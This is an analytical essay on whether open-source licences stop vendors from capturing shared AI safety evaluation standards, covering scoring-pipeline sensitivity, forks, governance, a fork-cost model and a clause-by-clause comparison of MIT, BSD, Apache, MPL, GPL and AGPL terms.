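# Whether Open Licensing Prevents Capture of Shared Technical Safety Standards

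## Standards, open licences and the meaning of capture

A technical standard is an agreed rule, format or test that many parties follow. In AI safety, such standards increasingly take the form of open-source code, including software for testing models, tools for attacking them to find weaknesses, security frameworks and assessment specifications. People have asked for much longer in software generally than in AI whether an open licence prevents one company, or a few acting together, from controlling a standard built from such code. Such control seems unlikely because anyone may copy and change the code.

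EleutherAI, a research group, maintains one widely used piece of this code, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which runs tests on AI models and scores the results. According to its documentation (*lm-eval 0.4.12*, 2026), the harness covers more than 60 academic benchmarks, researchers have used it in hundreds of papers, and dozens of organisations, including NVIDIA and Cohere, use it internally. It also produced the scores for the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models on the website Hugging Face. Someone decides how the harness reads a model's answer and when that answer counts as correct.

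That decision can greatly affect a model's score. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared different implementations of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and found that they gave widely different scores and even ranked the models differently. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the same set of model outputs scored from 54.59% to 90.37%, depending on which of three rules extracted the answer from the text.

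Safety test results also depend on the choice of benchmark. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compares five benchmarks, each with its own harmful requests and scorer, by running every set of requests under every scorer on 13 open models. The study generated each response once and reused it, so for any one set of requests only the scoring differed. On the requests from ForbiddenQuestions, that benchmark's own scorer, which treats almost any answer as unsafe, marked 97.4% of responses unsafe. The JailbreakBench scorer, which looks for specific harmful detail, marked about 12% of the same responses unsafe. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks across benchmarks, but models in the middle moved a good deal, one of them by nine positions, which would matter to vendors in close competition.

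Strictly speaking, only those who may merge changes into the main copy of EleutherAI's harness can change what counts as a pass there. The licence guarantees everyone else the right to change their own copy, but the scores from a changed copy are no longer the ones other people quote.

### The parts of a standard

*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated use and that nobody is obliged to follow. A harness does not meet this definition just because hundreds of laboratories run it, but engineers still call it a de facto standard, meaning one established by common use. A vendor can gain as much from controlling a de facto standard as from controlling a formal one, so both kinds matter here.

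A specification is the written text of a standard. A reference implementation is working software that shows, and sometimes defines, what the specification requires. *Open Source Software reference implementations for standards* (Gamalielsson, Lundell and colleagues, 2024) cites a definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) under which this software is the "definitive interpretation" of the requirements. Ordinary language leaves gaps, and programmers fill them by looking at what the reference software does. The software's maintainers can therefore change the standard in practice by changing the code. The paper quotes earlier work by Blind and Boehm: "Finding and fixing a bug in the reference implementation essentially changes the standard."

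The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's core protocols. Under its 1996 rules, a text could become a "draft standard" only after developers had built at least two independent implementations, from different code bases, that worked with each other. This was a safeguard against capture, because if both implementations work, an outsider can probably build a third from the text without copying anyone's code.

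A conformance test determines whether a product may claim to meet the standard. NIST's *What is this thing called Conformance?* distinguishes running the tests from validation and certification. Validation means running an official test suite in a prescribed way. In certification, an organisation acknowledges the result and may issue a certificate or brand. NIST points out that tests can only demonstrate non-conformance. A product that passes every test may still break a requirement that the tests don't cover.

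In traditional industries a committee might own the text, several firms write the software and a laboratory does the testing. AI evaluation tends to fold all of this into one code repository. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, express the score *S* of a model *m* as a chain of five stages:

*S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))*

Here *D* is the set of questions, *P* turns them into prompts, *I* runs the model, *E* extracts and scores the answers, and *A* combines the results. A change at any stage can change the score even if the model stays the same. Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, one of which, RedSage-Bench, cut off a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it hit a line break before giving an answer. When they let it finish and removed the reasoning from the output,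 its score rose by 85.9 percentage points.

They also wrote a common harness for all eight benchmarks. When it was used, nine of ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. They offer it as a diagnostic tool, not as the one correct evaluator. That seems right, since several of its settings have defensible alternatives, and openness doesn't remove the need for someone to choose among them.

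### Open licences and forks

Copyright law generally forbids people to copy software without the owner's permission, and the owner can sue those who do. An open-source licence gives everyone that permission in advance, as Blue Oak Council's *Open Software Licensing Primer* explains. The Open Source Initiative, which approves such licences, reserves the term "open source" for software that anyone can use for any purpose, change, and share in its original or changed form.

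Permissive licences, such as MIT, BSD and Apache 2.0, let a company distribute a modified version without its source code. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same licence. Weak copyleft limits that requirement to certain files or libraries. The Open Source Initiative's *Permissive and Copyleft Are Not Antonyms* objects to contrasting the two terms, because doing so makes copyleft sound like a restriction when all open licences are permissive. That is a fair complaint about the wording, but the licences still differ in effect, because a permissive licence lets a dominant vendor improve shared code and keep the improvements closed.

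Every open-source licence allows a fork, which is an independent continuation of a project from a copy of its code. The harness lmms-eval, which tests models on images and other media as well as text, began as a fork of EleutherAI's harness, and EleutherAI now recommends it to users who need a broader range of such tests. Wheeler (2006), in *Open Standards, Open Source*, argues that the right to fork distinguishes a standard's lone open implementation from a lone proprietary one. If one company owns the only implementation, users have no alternative, but an open project still carries "the seeds of a competing project". Somebody has to pay to maintain the competitor, and users have to be willing to move to it.

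### When control amounts to capture

The word "capture" comes from the study of government regulators. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in The New Rambler, quotes the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, who define regulatory capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry, through the industry's intent and action. They complain that most people who allege capture never make a rigorous causal argument. Carpenter adds in ProMarket that society has not agreed on how to measure capture or what its warning signs are, and that the public interest is hard to define.

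Technical standards make both problems worse. No statute defines the public interest in a scoring rule, and people rarely record their motives. An article by BTW Media on the IETF describes capture without reference to intent. A vendor may reach a controlling position through good engineering, or because nobody else could fund the work, and in either case everyone else depends on it.

It's better, then, to define capture by powers that an outsider can check. A standard is captured when a vendor or small aligned group can steer or block it, or decide who conforms, to its own advantage, and others cannot practically undo the result. Four questions test for this:

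- Who can change the standard, including any code that defines it in practice?
- Who can block a change that others want?
- Who decides whether a product conforms?
- Can those who disagree leave at a cost they can bear?

Most disputed cases depend on how hard it is for users to leave a standard. A vendor may fully control a standard and still have captured very little if its users could switch to another in an afternoon. Besides spending engineering time, users who switch lose any certificate that customers ask for and the ability to compare new results with older ones.

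Popularity alone is not capture. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, announced in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it would replace its own evaluation framework with Inspect, the open toolkit of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Apollo chose freely after a three-month trial and, AISI reports, cited features that would have taken it months to build. Still, every such decision makes it harder to leave later, because the abandoned alternative stops improving.

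Technical leadership is harder to distinguish from capture, since a leader often writes most of the text and code. BTW Media proposes checking whether the work stays contestable. A specification written mostly by one vendor can meet that test if others implement it independently and without legal restrictions. Under healthy leadership, a rival with a sound technical objection can get the specification changed, or can build its own version and keep its customers. By this test, EleutherAI's harness looks popular rather than captured. EleutherAI controls the main copy, but it has no commercial model whose sales would benefit from more lenient scoring, and at least one fork has developed separately with EleutherAI's approval.

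Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter conclude from recent research on regulators that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional". In a standard, a vendor may control one optional feature while the rest of the standard stays open.

### Nine means of control

A vendor can seek control of a standard in nine main places, and a software licence directly addresses only one of them.

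| Means of control | What the holder can do | Does a software licence reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code copyright | Decide who may copy and change the software | Yes |
| Patents | Demand payment from those who implement the standard, or sue them | In part, through a patent grant |
| Names and trademarks | Decide which products may carry the name | No |
| Specification text | Rewrite the rules, or forbid others to publish a variant | Only if the text has an open licence too |
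| Conformance tests | Decide who passes | In part: the test code, but not the right to certify |
| Right to accept changes | Admit or refuse other people's work in the main copy | No |
| Default distribution | Put one version or setting in front of most users | No |
| Hosted services | Run the version that everyone connects to | Rarely |
| Committee votes | Approve or stop formal adoption | No |

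An open licence binds those who receive the code, but not the party that owns the copyright. Many projects ask outside contributors to sign a contributor agreement, a contract that gives the project extra rights over their code. The Open Source Initiative notes that some of these agreements let the project distribute contributions under any licence it wants. The owner can then relicense the code, issuing later versions under different terms, although copies already in circulation keep the old terms.

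A patent grant is a licence term that lets others use contributors' patents covering the code. Gamalielsson and colleagues list Apache 2.0 and version 3 of the GPL among the licences with an explicit patent clause. The grant does not cover patents held by companies that never contributed.

The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Communities and Trademarks* (2020) explains that anyone may fork the code, but a trademark identifies one particular source of it, and a single company that owns the mark has an advantage over everyone else in the project. One remedy is for a neutral non-profit foundation to hold the name and other assets so that no vendor owns them. Developers also often build a brand name into a program's interfaces, and *Trademark Undefined* (2022) warns that this is worst where the name affects the messages that programs exchange. A fork that removes the name there puts compatibility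 at risk.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, keeps text, software and tests under separate terms, as its *Copyrights for documents, software, tests* sets out. Its terms for tests show how a standards body can license test code openly and still control claims of conformance. W3C's *Test suites licenses* offers the same tests under two licences. Under a BSD licence, developers may alter the tests but may not use the altered versions to claim conformance. W3C's own licence allows conformance claims but forbids any changes to the tests. This restriction is reasonable, because a test that each vendor could rewrite for itself would certify nothing. But if a single vendor controlled the tests, the same arrangement would let it decide who conforms.

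Whoever runs the main repository has the right to accept changes. *Permission Beyond Licensing* describes it as a sure sign of trouble when a company's employees make changes in private and then throw them "over the wall" to the community. But restricted access can also be innocent. For example, the non-profit that maintains a large collection of ready-made tests for Inspect accepts code only from contributors it has approved beforehand, according to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*.

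Distribution matters because most people use the software they receive. BTW Media observes that if the dominant product turns on an optional feature by default, services that want to reach its users may have to support that feature. Hosting gives a provider more control, since users never receive the software. The Open Source Initiative explains that letting people use a program on a server does not generally count as distributing it, so most copyleft conditions do not apply.

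Software licences have the least influence over committee votes. The EU's AI Act relies on technical standards to make its broad duties concrete, and a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC writes those standards. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the committee's members as mostly from industry. Academics and civil society groups may join, but few do, often because they lack the resources or don't know that they can. The European Commission may issue its own binding specifications only if the committee's process fails.

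### What different kinds of evidence can show

The right to fork may restrain a vendor even in matters the licence does not govern, because a maintainer who refuses every outside change risks losing users to a rival copy. Economists can work out from theory when that threat should succeed, but not how often the necessary conditions hold. Licences set out what a vendor may do, but companies leave many of their rights unused, so the texts alone cannot show how vendors behave.

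Gamalielsson and colleagues found open-source implementations for all 24 standards they examined, three from each of eight standards bodies. Because they had looked for standards with such implementations, the result shows that these exist in very different settings, but not how common they are. Wheeler could not find a successful open standard without an open-source implementation. He thinks it more likely that open source has become so widespread that any successful standard attracts an implementation, though the pattern could instead mean that open code helps standards succeed.

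Case histories can trace how a vendor gained or lost control of a standard, but people tend to write up the dramatic ones and pass over standards that stayed shared without a fight. Court cases can bring out internal documents and sworn testimony that companies would not volunteer. However, they cover only disputes that somebody thought worth the expense, and judges rule on whether particular laws were broken, which is not always the same as whether a standard was captured. For the AI safety tools of 2025 and 2026, repositories, charters and membership lists show who holds which powers now. It is much harder to know how the holders would use those powers if a large sale or a regulator's approval depended on the result.

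## Theoretical arguments for and against open licensing as a defence

In *Open Source Licensing and Scattering Opportunism in Software Standards* (2007), Greg Vetter, a law professor at the University of Houston, gave a detailed theoretical reason to expect an open licence to protect a standard. He argued that companies find it harder to bend a standard to their own advantage when it takes the form of working code that everyone can read. He had in mind standards that aim to make products work together, as many software standards do.

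### Opportunism in writing and implementing a standard

Everyone gains when many products follow one standard, but each company that helps write the standard also hopes to profit from its own products. Vetter calls it opportunism when a company increases its private gain at the expense of the shared benefit.

Some opportunism happens while a committee is still writing the standard. The committee has to combine its members' technical preferences, and members may present a competitive strategy as a technical preference. For example, a company with the cheapest process for making pipes from one material would like the standard to require that material. In a "patent ambush", a member steers the text towards technology on which it holds a patent, or soon will, without disclosing this until the committee has approved the standard. Members can also trade votes or control the agenda.

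Companies get another chance to capture a standard when they build products. A company can adopt the standard, add its own features and keep the code for them secret, which Vetter calls over-implementation. If most people come to use the company's version, the original standard falls out of use. This strategy is also known as "embrace, extend, extinguish". Vetter cites the European Commission's finding that Microsoft had extended Kerberos, a protocol for checking users' identities, beyond the published standard.

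Under-implementation means claiming to follow a standard while supporting it badly. Most customers never use every function of a program, so they may not notice the gaps. Vetter gives the example of a vendor that tests its code thoroughly with its own products but much less with other companies'. A customer who connects a rival's product then gets slow responses and has trouble working out which supplier is at fault.

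Secrecy helps with both. A buyer can measure the thickness of a pipe's wall, but software companies usually deliver only object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which reveals little about how the program works. The buyer can test the software, but the tests are rarely complete.

### Scattered strips and source code

Standards bodies usually fight opportunism with procedural rules. The US Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 reduces potential antitrust damages for standards bodies whose processes offer openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. Under such rules, members can monitor each other. Vetter accepts that this reduces opportunism, but factions can still manipulate the procedures.

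Vetter finds an alternative in the open fields of medieval England. Villagers farmed their own strips but grazed their sheep together across everyone's. The sheep trampled the soil but also manured it. A farmer with one compact plot could have the flock trample her neighbours' land by day and manure her own at night. The village could have made rules against this and watched for offenders. Following the legal scholar Henry Smith, Vetter argues that scattering each farmer's land in many irregular strips worked better, because nobody could easily direct the damage at others and keep the benefit. In Smith's theory, communities tend to redraw boundaries when doing so achieves more for the effort than policing behaviour.

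In Vetter's analogy, the compact plot is a company's secret implementation. A traditional committee publishes a specification, and each company writes its own code in private. If the committee instead issues the standard as working code under a copyleft licence, a company that extends it has to show the extension to competitors, who may copy it. Others can read the code to find gaps in a company's support for the standard. Vetter expects some companies to behave better even during drafting, because they know others will later see the result. Sharing one implementation may also save companies from each writing their own.

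The analogy with scattered strips of farmland fits the right to copy code better than the right to read it. The strips frustrated a selfish farmer even when nobody was watching, whereas published code exposes a skewed rule only if someone competent reads it. A competitor, however, can copy a useful extension without having to prove that anyone meant harm.

All of this depends on the type of licence. Vetter's definition of free and open-source software has five conditions: free use, available source code, the right to distribute original or modified versions, a patent licence from those who pass the software on, and the same conditions for every later version. Vetter excludes permissive licences because they do not require later versions to stay open, so the argument is no reason to think that MIT, BSD or Apache 2.0 prevents over-implementation.

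### The limits that Vetter concedes

A strict copyleft licence like the GPL can require a company to publish other code that it mixes closely with the licensed code, and few companies would adopt a standard that exposed their main product. Vetter therefore recommends an exemption that lets companies combine the standard's code with their own secret code, but admits that they might then act opportunistically through the secret part. For example, an AI company could run a shared test program exactly as published and train its closed model to do well on the questions in it.

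The open approach might also attract fewer companies than a traditional committee. If so, fewer patent holders would license their patents for the standard. Outsiders' patents remain as much of a threat as before. Companies may also delay adoption while they wait for others to write the shared code.

Vetter also notes, in a footnote, that open-source projects let people see the work and take part in it but don't necessarily offer due process, appeals or votes, and that an inner circle or founding group often makes the main design decisions. This matters a great deal for capture, because a committee that hands its standard over to an open-source project may lose its procedural protections. That loss is most serious when one vendor employs the inner circle.

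Forks can split a standard into incompatible versions. Vetter replies that secret extensions carry the same risk, and that the split need not be permanent because anyone may reuse an open fork's code. This reply is sound for copyleft code, but under a permissive licence one side could close its version and make a later merger impossible.

### An open implementation as arbiter

Even companies that want to cooperate sometimes read the same sentence of a specification differently. Several writers have proposed using open code to settle such disputes.

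In *IT standards and open source (repeat)*, software researcher Dirk Riehle distinguishes "honest" standards, on which vendors want to collaborate, from standards they create only to satisfy politicians or the public. He puts the internet protocol TCP/IP in the first group and Microsoft's Office file formats in the second. Every specification has gaps, but in an honest standard they are mistakes that the vendors will fix. Until then, somebody has to answer questions, and a mailing list of experts could do it. Riehle prefers an open reference implementation and advises people to be wary of any standard without one.

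Wheeler says that when someone proposed a change to the specification for OpenDocument, a file format for office documents, the developers often checked its effect on a particular implementation that everyone could inspect. Closed implementations can also reveal flaws in a specification, but their owners can hide some of those flaws.

In *An Economic Basis for Open Standards* (2005), the economist Rishab Ghosh judged standards by their effect on competition. His definition, as quoted in the blog post *Open Standards* (2005), allows one technology to hold a monopoly as long as there is "full competition in the market for products and services" based on it. Gamalielsson and colleagues report that Ghosh considered most formal software specifications insufficient and thought a reference implementation might have to supplement or even replace them. If the implementation is open source and well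 documented, any vendor can reproduce the technology without economic restrictions.

The drawback of using a reference implementation as the arbiter is that its maintainer then interprets the standard. *The Relationship Between Open Source Software and Standard Setting*, a European Commission report by Knut Blind and Mirko Boehm, describes an approach in which the reference implementation is correct by definition, and any other implementation is correct if and only if it works with the reference. Under this rule, bugs in the reference implementation are part of the standard until the maintainer decides otherwise. A vendor that maintained the reference implementation could quickly fix the bugs that hurt its own products and leave the ones that hurt its rivals.

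Making reference code binding also raises a technical problem. A program has to do everything in some particular way, including things the standard is meant to leave open. *Reference implementations are not normative* (Ertl, 2021) gives an example from the programming language Forth, where the reference code for one command, DEFER, happens to use another, CREATE. Other implementations should be free to build DEFER differently. If the reference code were binding, programmers could not tell which of its details were requirements and which were accidents.

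W3C ran into this problem with Web SQL, a proposed standard for databases inside web browsers. According to Chrome for Developers' *Deprecating and removing Web SQL*, its last version required browsers to "implement the SQL dialect supported by Sqlite 3.6.19", a specific version of one database program. SQLite's code was open to everyone, but W3C's *Web SQL Database* (2010) records that work on the standard stopped because every interested implementor had used SQLite and the process required several independent implementations.

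Sicking (2011) defended that requirement in a message to a W3C mailing list. He argued that SQLite might be popular at the time but abandoned ten years later. Some browser makers also refused to include it because using other people's code could expose them to copyright and patent lawsuits. Sicking did not fully share their worries, but thought the reason for a refusal made no practical difference, because if one browser refused, web developers could not rely on the same database language everywhere.

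A maintainer isn't completely free to change a standard either. In a 1996 discussion among compiler writers, Baker observed that customers follow what a dominant product actually does and ignore its documentation. Even IBM, Cray and DEC could not fix bugs in their compilers without risking their customers' anger. Users who depend on the current behaviour will resist harmful changes as well as good ones. Their resistance gives them some protection against a vendor that tries to skew an established standard, but none against a skew that was there from the start.

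An open implementation can show that a requirement is workable and expose ambiguities in the written standard, but treating it as the authority on what the standard means is risky. It is safer to keep the text authoritative and require a second implementation from different code, as the IETF's 1996 rules did, so that a disagreement between the two leads people to examine the text. With only one implementation, an ambiguity may go unnoticed.

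### When a threat to fork is credible

People who trust open licences to restrain vendors often rely more on the possibility of a fork than on actual forks. *Social and Political Infrastructure*, a chapter in a guide to running open-source projects, calls this possibility the "indispensable ingredient" that holds developers together. A fork is usually bad for everyone, so the more serious the threat, the more willing developers are to compromise. *Code Forking, Governance, and Sustainability in Open Source Software* (Nyman and Lindman, 2013) likewise treats the ability to fork as a central freedom and a means of governing projects.

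*Governance without rules* uses the same idea to explain why some projects do well under a "dictator", a single leader with the final say. A leader who abuses the position may lose the project to a fork, even though the project's governance documents don't mention a right to fork. A standards body needs more rules to protect its members if they cannot take the work elsewhere.

A simple model shows how much protection the threat provides. The figures in it are invented for illustration. Suppose that *N* organisations use a standard that a vendor has skewed in its own favour, and that the skew costs each of them *h* dollars a year. Moving to a fork would cost each organisation *s* dollars a year, with any one-off expense spread over the years of use. Maintaining the fork would cost *M* dollars a year in total. If they all move, together they avoid a loss of *Nh* and pay *Ns + M*. The fork is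 worthwhile for the group only if

*h > s + M/N*

If 40 organisations share maintenance costs of $1.5 million equally, each pays $37,500. With switching costs of $30,000 each, the fork saves them money only if the skew costs each of them more than $67,500 a year. If maintenance costs $400,000, that threshold falls to $40,000. The table also shows what happens when fewer organisations share the cost.

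| Organisations sharing the fork | Limit if maintenance costs $1.5 million | Limit if maintenance costs $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $67,500 | $40,000 |
| 20 | $105,000 | $50,000 |
| 10 | $180,000 | $70,000 |

An open licence removes the legal barrier to forking and saves the organisations from writing a replacement from scratch. But it does not remove *s* or *M*, and the vendor may be able to raise both. The vendor can raise *M* by changing the main version often, so that keeping a fork compatible takes more work. It can raise *s* by tying a certificate to the main version.

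The defenders are right that the threat of a fork restrains the vendor, even if no fork ever happens, but it only limits the losses the vendor can impose. With the higher maintenance cost, those losses can reach almost $67,500 a year for each of the 40 organisations, or nearly $2.7 million in total, before the organisations have reason to leave. Forks could be rare because vendors behave well to avoid them or because users cannot afford them, so their rarity is hard to interpret.

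The model assumes that everyone moves together, which makes forking look easier than it is. Suppose the skew costs each organisation $100,000 a year and maintenance costs $1.5 million. At least 22 of the 40 must then share the cost for the fork to save them money. Each would save more if the others paid, since the fork would also be open and it could use the code for free, so all 40 may wait for someone else to start.

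Network effects make this worse. A standard is more useful when more people share it, so the cost of leaving depends on how many others leave. Suppose an organisation that moves loses $2,000 a year for every organisation that stays behind, because their results are no longer comparable, on top of the $30,000. The first to leave would face costs of $108,000 to escape a loss of $100,000, so it would stay even if somebody else paid for all the maintenance. Yet if all 40 left together, each would be $32,500 a year better off.

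Real organisations also differ in size and in how much the skew hurts them. A vendor could make private concessions to the two or three that could maintain a fork, leaving the rest with a legal right to fork that they cannot afford to use. But a foundation or public agency might pay for the maintenance, which would remove *M* from the calculation and make it easier for the first few organisations to move.

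The model includes only the costs to those who move. *Standardization and the Open Web*, published in A List Apart, warns that forking a specification creates rival camps with an incentive to emphasise their differences. Companies that had no part in the dispute but have to support both versions then bear the extra cost.

### Power that a licence leaves in place

In *Open (For Business)*, David Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker (2023) are sceptical about what openness can do against large companies. The paper, which later appeared in *Nature* as *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, concerns AI systems as a whole. They argue that people have carried over ideas about openness from software to AI without noticing how much else AI requires, such as data, labour and computing power. Openness can let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a system, but it does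 not by itself reduce the concentration of power in the industry. They point out that large technology companies have long absorbed open-source projects into their businesses, and that talk of "open" AI can help those companies keep their position.

In the terms of the model, a dominant company can easily pay *M*, and its critics cannot. The company can also afford to give the code away because it makes its money elsewhere. This is a serious objection to the idea that a licence makes companies equal. The objection is weaker for test software than for AI models, because a few engineers can maintain a scoring program, while training a leading model takes enormous resources. But a small group that can afford to maintain a forked test may still be unable to afford to run it on every important model, or may lack the necessary access.

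Mark Nottingham chairs the working group on HTTP, the web's basic protocol. In a 2024 article on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, he called an open process necessary but insufficient for good governance of standards bodies. Anyone may join the work, but contributing usefully takes expertise, a lot of time and frequent international travel. A small group of specialists often controls each subject, and an outsider whose idea conflicts with their thinking is unlikely to succeed.

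Nottingham gives more weight to the licence on the specification's text. Whoever holds the copyright has a monopoly on defining the standard and can keep the work in one place even when another organisation would do it better. A single well-run body can keep products compatible, but the monopoly is dangerous if someone captures the body or its money runs out. A right to modify the text can let the work continue elsewhere when the process fails. W3C normally forbids modified versions of its specifications, but it published some HTML documents under more permissive terms, which allowed HTML, the language of web pages, to move to another group, the WHATWG.

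Nottingham (2026), in *The Power of 'No' in Internet Standards*, argues that most of the power over internet standards lies outside the documents. Companies choose whether to adopt a standard, so a company with a dominant browser or operating system can make a specification pointless by declining to implement it. Nottingham once heard an engineer from a very large technology company announce publicly that its product would not implement a specification, clearly implying that the working group should not bother with it. Engineers often have good reasons to refuse, and no licence can make a company implement a specification it doesn't want.

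A dominant product can also change a standard without anyone planning it. *The S in Interoperability* describes a web security feature that checks whether a script matches an expected code. All the examples in the specification used the same alphabet for this code. About ten years after the specification was published, a website failed in Firefox, and the developers traced the problem to another, dominant browser that departed from the examples. The standard was then changed to accept the departure, without anyone needing control of the text or the licence to bring this about.

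A week after the article on refusals, Nottingham's *The Internet Isn't Facebook* (2026) argued that the internet's openness makes it harder to govern but more resistant to capture. New services can join without permission and no single party is in charge, so nobody can gain control by buying or pressuring one organisation. This kind of openness depends on having many independent participants, so a single repository managed by one company lacks it under any licence. An open licence allows others to build independent versions, but it helps resist capture only if they do so and people use those versions.

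### Interoperability standards and safety standards

Vetter's argument and the fork model both assume that a bad standard hurts the people who use it. This is usually true of interoperability standards. If a company departs from a shared file format, its customers cannot open other people's documents, so they complain or buy something else. This harms the companies that adopt the format and gives them a reason to pay for a better version.

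Safety tests can work differently, because the organisations that adopt a test are often the ones whose products it judges. A lenient test may save them money and let them release products sooner, while other people bear the harm if a product is dangerous. In that case *h* is negative for the adopters, and a stricter fork is never worthwhile for them, even if switching and maintenance cost nothing. Suppose a lenient test saves each of 40 companies $50,000 a year and causes $10 million of harm to the public. The condition for a worthwhile fork does not include the $10 million. This suggests that the threat of a fork may be weakest where the public needs it most, though this is an inference from the model, not a finding from a study of how companies choose safety tests.

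The right to fork could even make matters worse. A company that dislikes a strict test can legally publish a milder version and report its results on that. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison of scorers shows how much such a change can alter the result. A company that departs from an interoperability standard soon discovers that its product no longer connects, whereas those who adopt a weak safety test may learn of the weakness only after an accident.

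Some adopters will still want a strict test. A company with an unusually safe product could use one to stand out from its rivals. Others may fear that a lenient test would hurt them too, if an accident at one company brought lawsuits or harsh regulation on the whole industry. A vendor can also skew a safety standard by making it too strict for a competitor's technology. Vetter cites disputes of this kind over electrical conduit and underground tank liners, in which the companies on the losing side had strong reason to fight back.

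Governments, insurers and large customers have more reason than vendors to want a demanding test, and an open licence lets them maintain one. They still need access to the products and enough influence to make vendors care about the results. A regulator or major buyer can require its own version of the test as a condition of approval or purchase. Researchers can't impose a test, but if the code is open they can read it and publish any evidence that it passes dangerous products.

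## What the licence texts allow a dominant vendor to do

Researchers can check a shared safety test properly only if they can get the code that produces the scores. Open-source licences differ on when a vendor must hand over code it has changed and on what happens to the vendor's patents. Of six common licences, MIT, BSD 3-Clause and Apache 2.0 are permissive, the Mozilla Public License (MPL) 2.0 is weak copyleft, and the GPL and the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), both in version 3, are full copyleft. The AGPL also has a rule for software that people use over a network.

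One hypothetical case can test all six. A company that sells AI models takes an evaluation harness that many laboratories share. It adds a closed-source module that scores answers by a new method, and lets customers use the modified harness through its website. It holds a patent on the scoring method and keeps the harness's well-known name.

### The duty to publish changes

*The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016) calls the MIT licence the most popular open-source licence. The licence, reproduced in SPDX's *MIT License*, lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as copies carry the copyright notice and the licence. BSD 3-Clause, in the Open Source Initiative's *The 3-Clause BSD License*, has similar conditions and adds one about names. Under the Apache licence, in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0*, anyone who distributes a changed version must mark the files they changed, but may put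 their own changes under different terms. None of these three licences requires anyone to supply source code.

MPL 2.0 applies file by file. The Open Source Initiative's *Mozilla Public License 2.0* defines a modification as a changed file, or a new file that contains some of the original code. Anyone who distributes the software must make the source of those files available. The owner of code in other files can license it on any terms, even if it is part of the same program.

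The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007) is meant to keep all versions of a program free for all its users, so it applies to the program as a whole. SPDX's *GNU Affero General Public License v3.0* (AGPL) has almost the same wording apart from its network rule. It requires a company that passes on a modified version to license "the entire work, as a whole" on the same terms and provide the source. This does not apply to separate, independent programs that merely come on the same disk.

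| Licence | Source code to provide | What triggers this duty | Express patent grant | What a company may lose if it brings a patent suit over the code | Right to use the project's name | Closed additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | Nothing | No | No stated penalty | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| BSD 3-Clause | None | Nothing | No | No stated penalty | Not for endorsement without permission | Allowed |
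| Apache 2.0 | None | Nothing | Yes | Its patent licences for that software | Only to describe the software's origin | Allowed |
| MPL 2.0 | Original and changed files | Distribution | Yes | Its copyright and patent licences | None | Allowed in separate files |
| GPL version 3 | Whole program | Distribution | Yes | Potentially all its rights in the program | None | Only if the company doesn't distribute the program |
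| AGPL version 3 | Whole program | Distribution, or remote use of a modified version | Yes | Potentially all its rights in the program | None | Only if outsiders neither receive nor use the program |

### A secret module on a hosted service

None of the six licences stops the company from writing the secret module and using it internally. The GNU Project, which created the GPL, says in its FAQ that nobody has to release a modified version. The company can also hire outside programmers to write the module or rent servers to run it, and the GPL and AGPL allow this without a public release if the contractors work exclusively on the company's behalf.

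The licences differ once customers start using the website. MIT, BSD and Apache never require the vendor to provide source code. MPL and the GPL require it only when the vendor distributes copies of the software, and these customers receive only scores. According to the AGPL's preamble, the GPL lets someone run a modified program on a public server "without ever releasing its source code to the public".

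The AGPL closes this gap for modified programs. *Reading AGPL* (2021), a guide for newcomers, directs readers who already know the GPL to section 13. That section requires the company to offer the source code, free of charge, to everyone who interacts with its modified version over a network. Only those users must receive the offer, but any of them may then publish the code.

The company might still keep its method secret by splitting the system in two. In the stages Berriche and colleagues describe, the model finishes its answers before scoring begins, so the company could run the unchanged harness to collect answers and then pass them to a separate, closed scoring program. Section 13 would not apply to the harness because it covers only modified versions. This split would be harder to defend if the harness called the scorer directly after every answer, because the AGPL's definition of source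 code includes linked subprograms that the work is "specifically designed to require". A court might have to decide the cases in between.

If the company tests its own models privately on the modified harness and publishes only the scores, for example in a sales brochure, none of the licences requires it to provide the code, because no outsider has received a copy of the program or used it over a network. The AGPL applies to a program's output only if the output is itself a work that the licence covers, and a table of scores normally isn't. This matters more for safety tests than for most software, because people rely on the published results without running the test themselves. A customer or regulator who wants to see the scoring code needs a contract or a law that requires the company to show it.

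The company would face more duties if it sent customers a copy to install themselves. Under MPL, it would have to provide the source of the harness files, including any it had changed to call the scorer, but it could keep the scorer closed in its own file. Customers would see where the program sends each answer but not how the scorer calculates the score. Under the GPL or AGPL, customers could demand the scorer's source too, if it formed part of the same program. Under MIT, BSD or Apache, the company could still deliver only object code with the required notices.

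### The patent on the scoring method

Copyright does not stop a rival from writing its own program to score answers in the same way, but a patent can. The patent may therefore be more useful to the company than keeping its code secret, because even someone who worked out the method independently would need permission to use it.

Apache 2.0 prevents a company from adding its patented method to shared code and later demanding payment from those who use that code. Sinclair's *Licence Profile* describes the licence as building on licences like BSD and MIT with a more developed copyright licence and a patent licence. Under the patent licence, each contributor lets everyone use the patents that its contribution necessarily infringes, either alone or in combination with the project it was submitted to.

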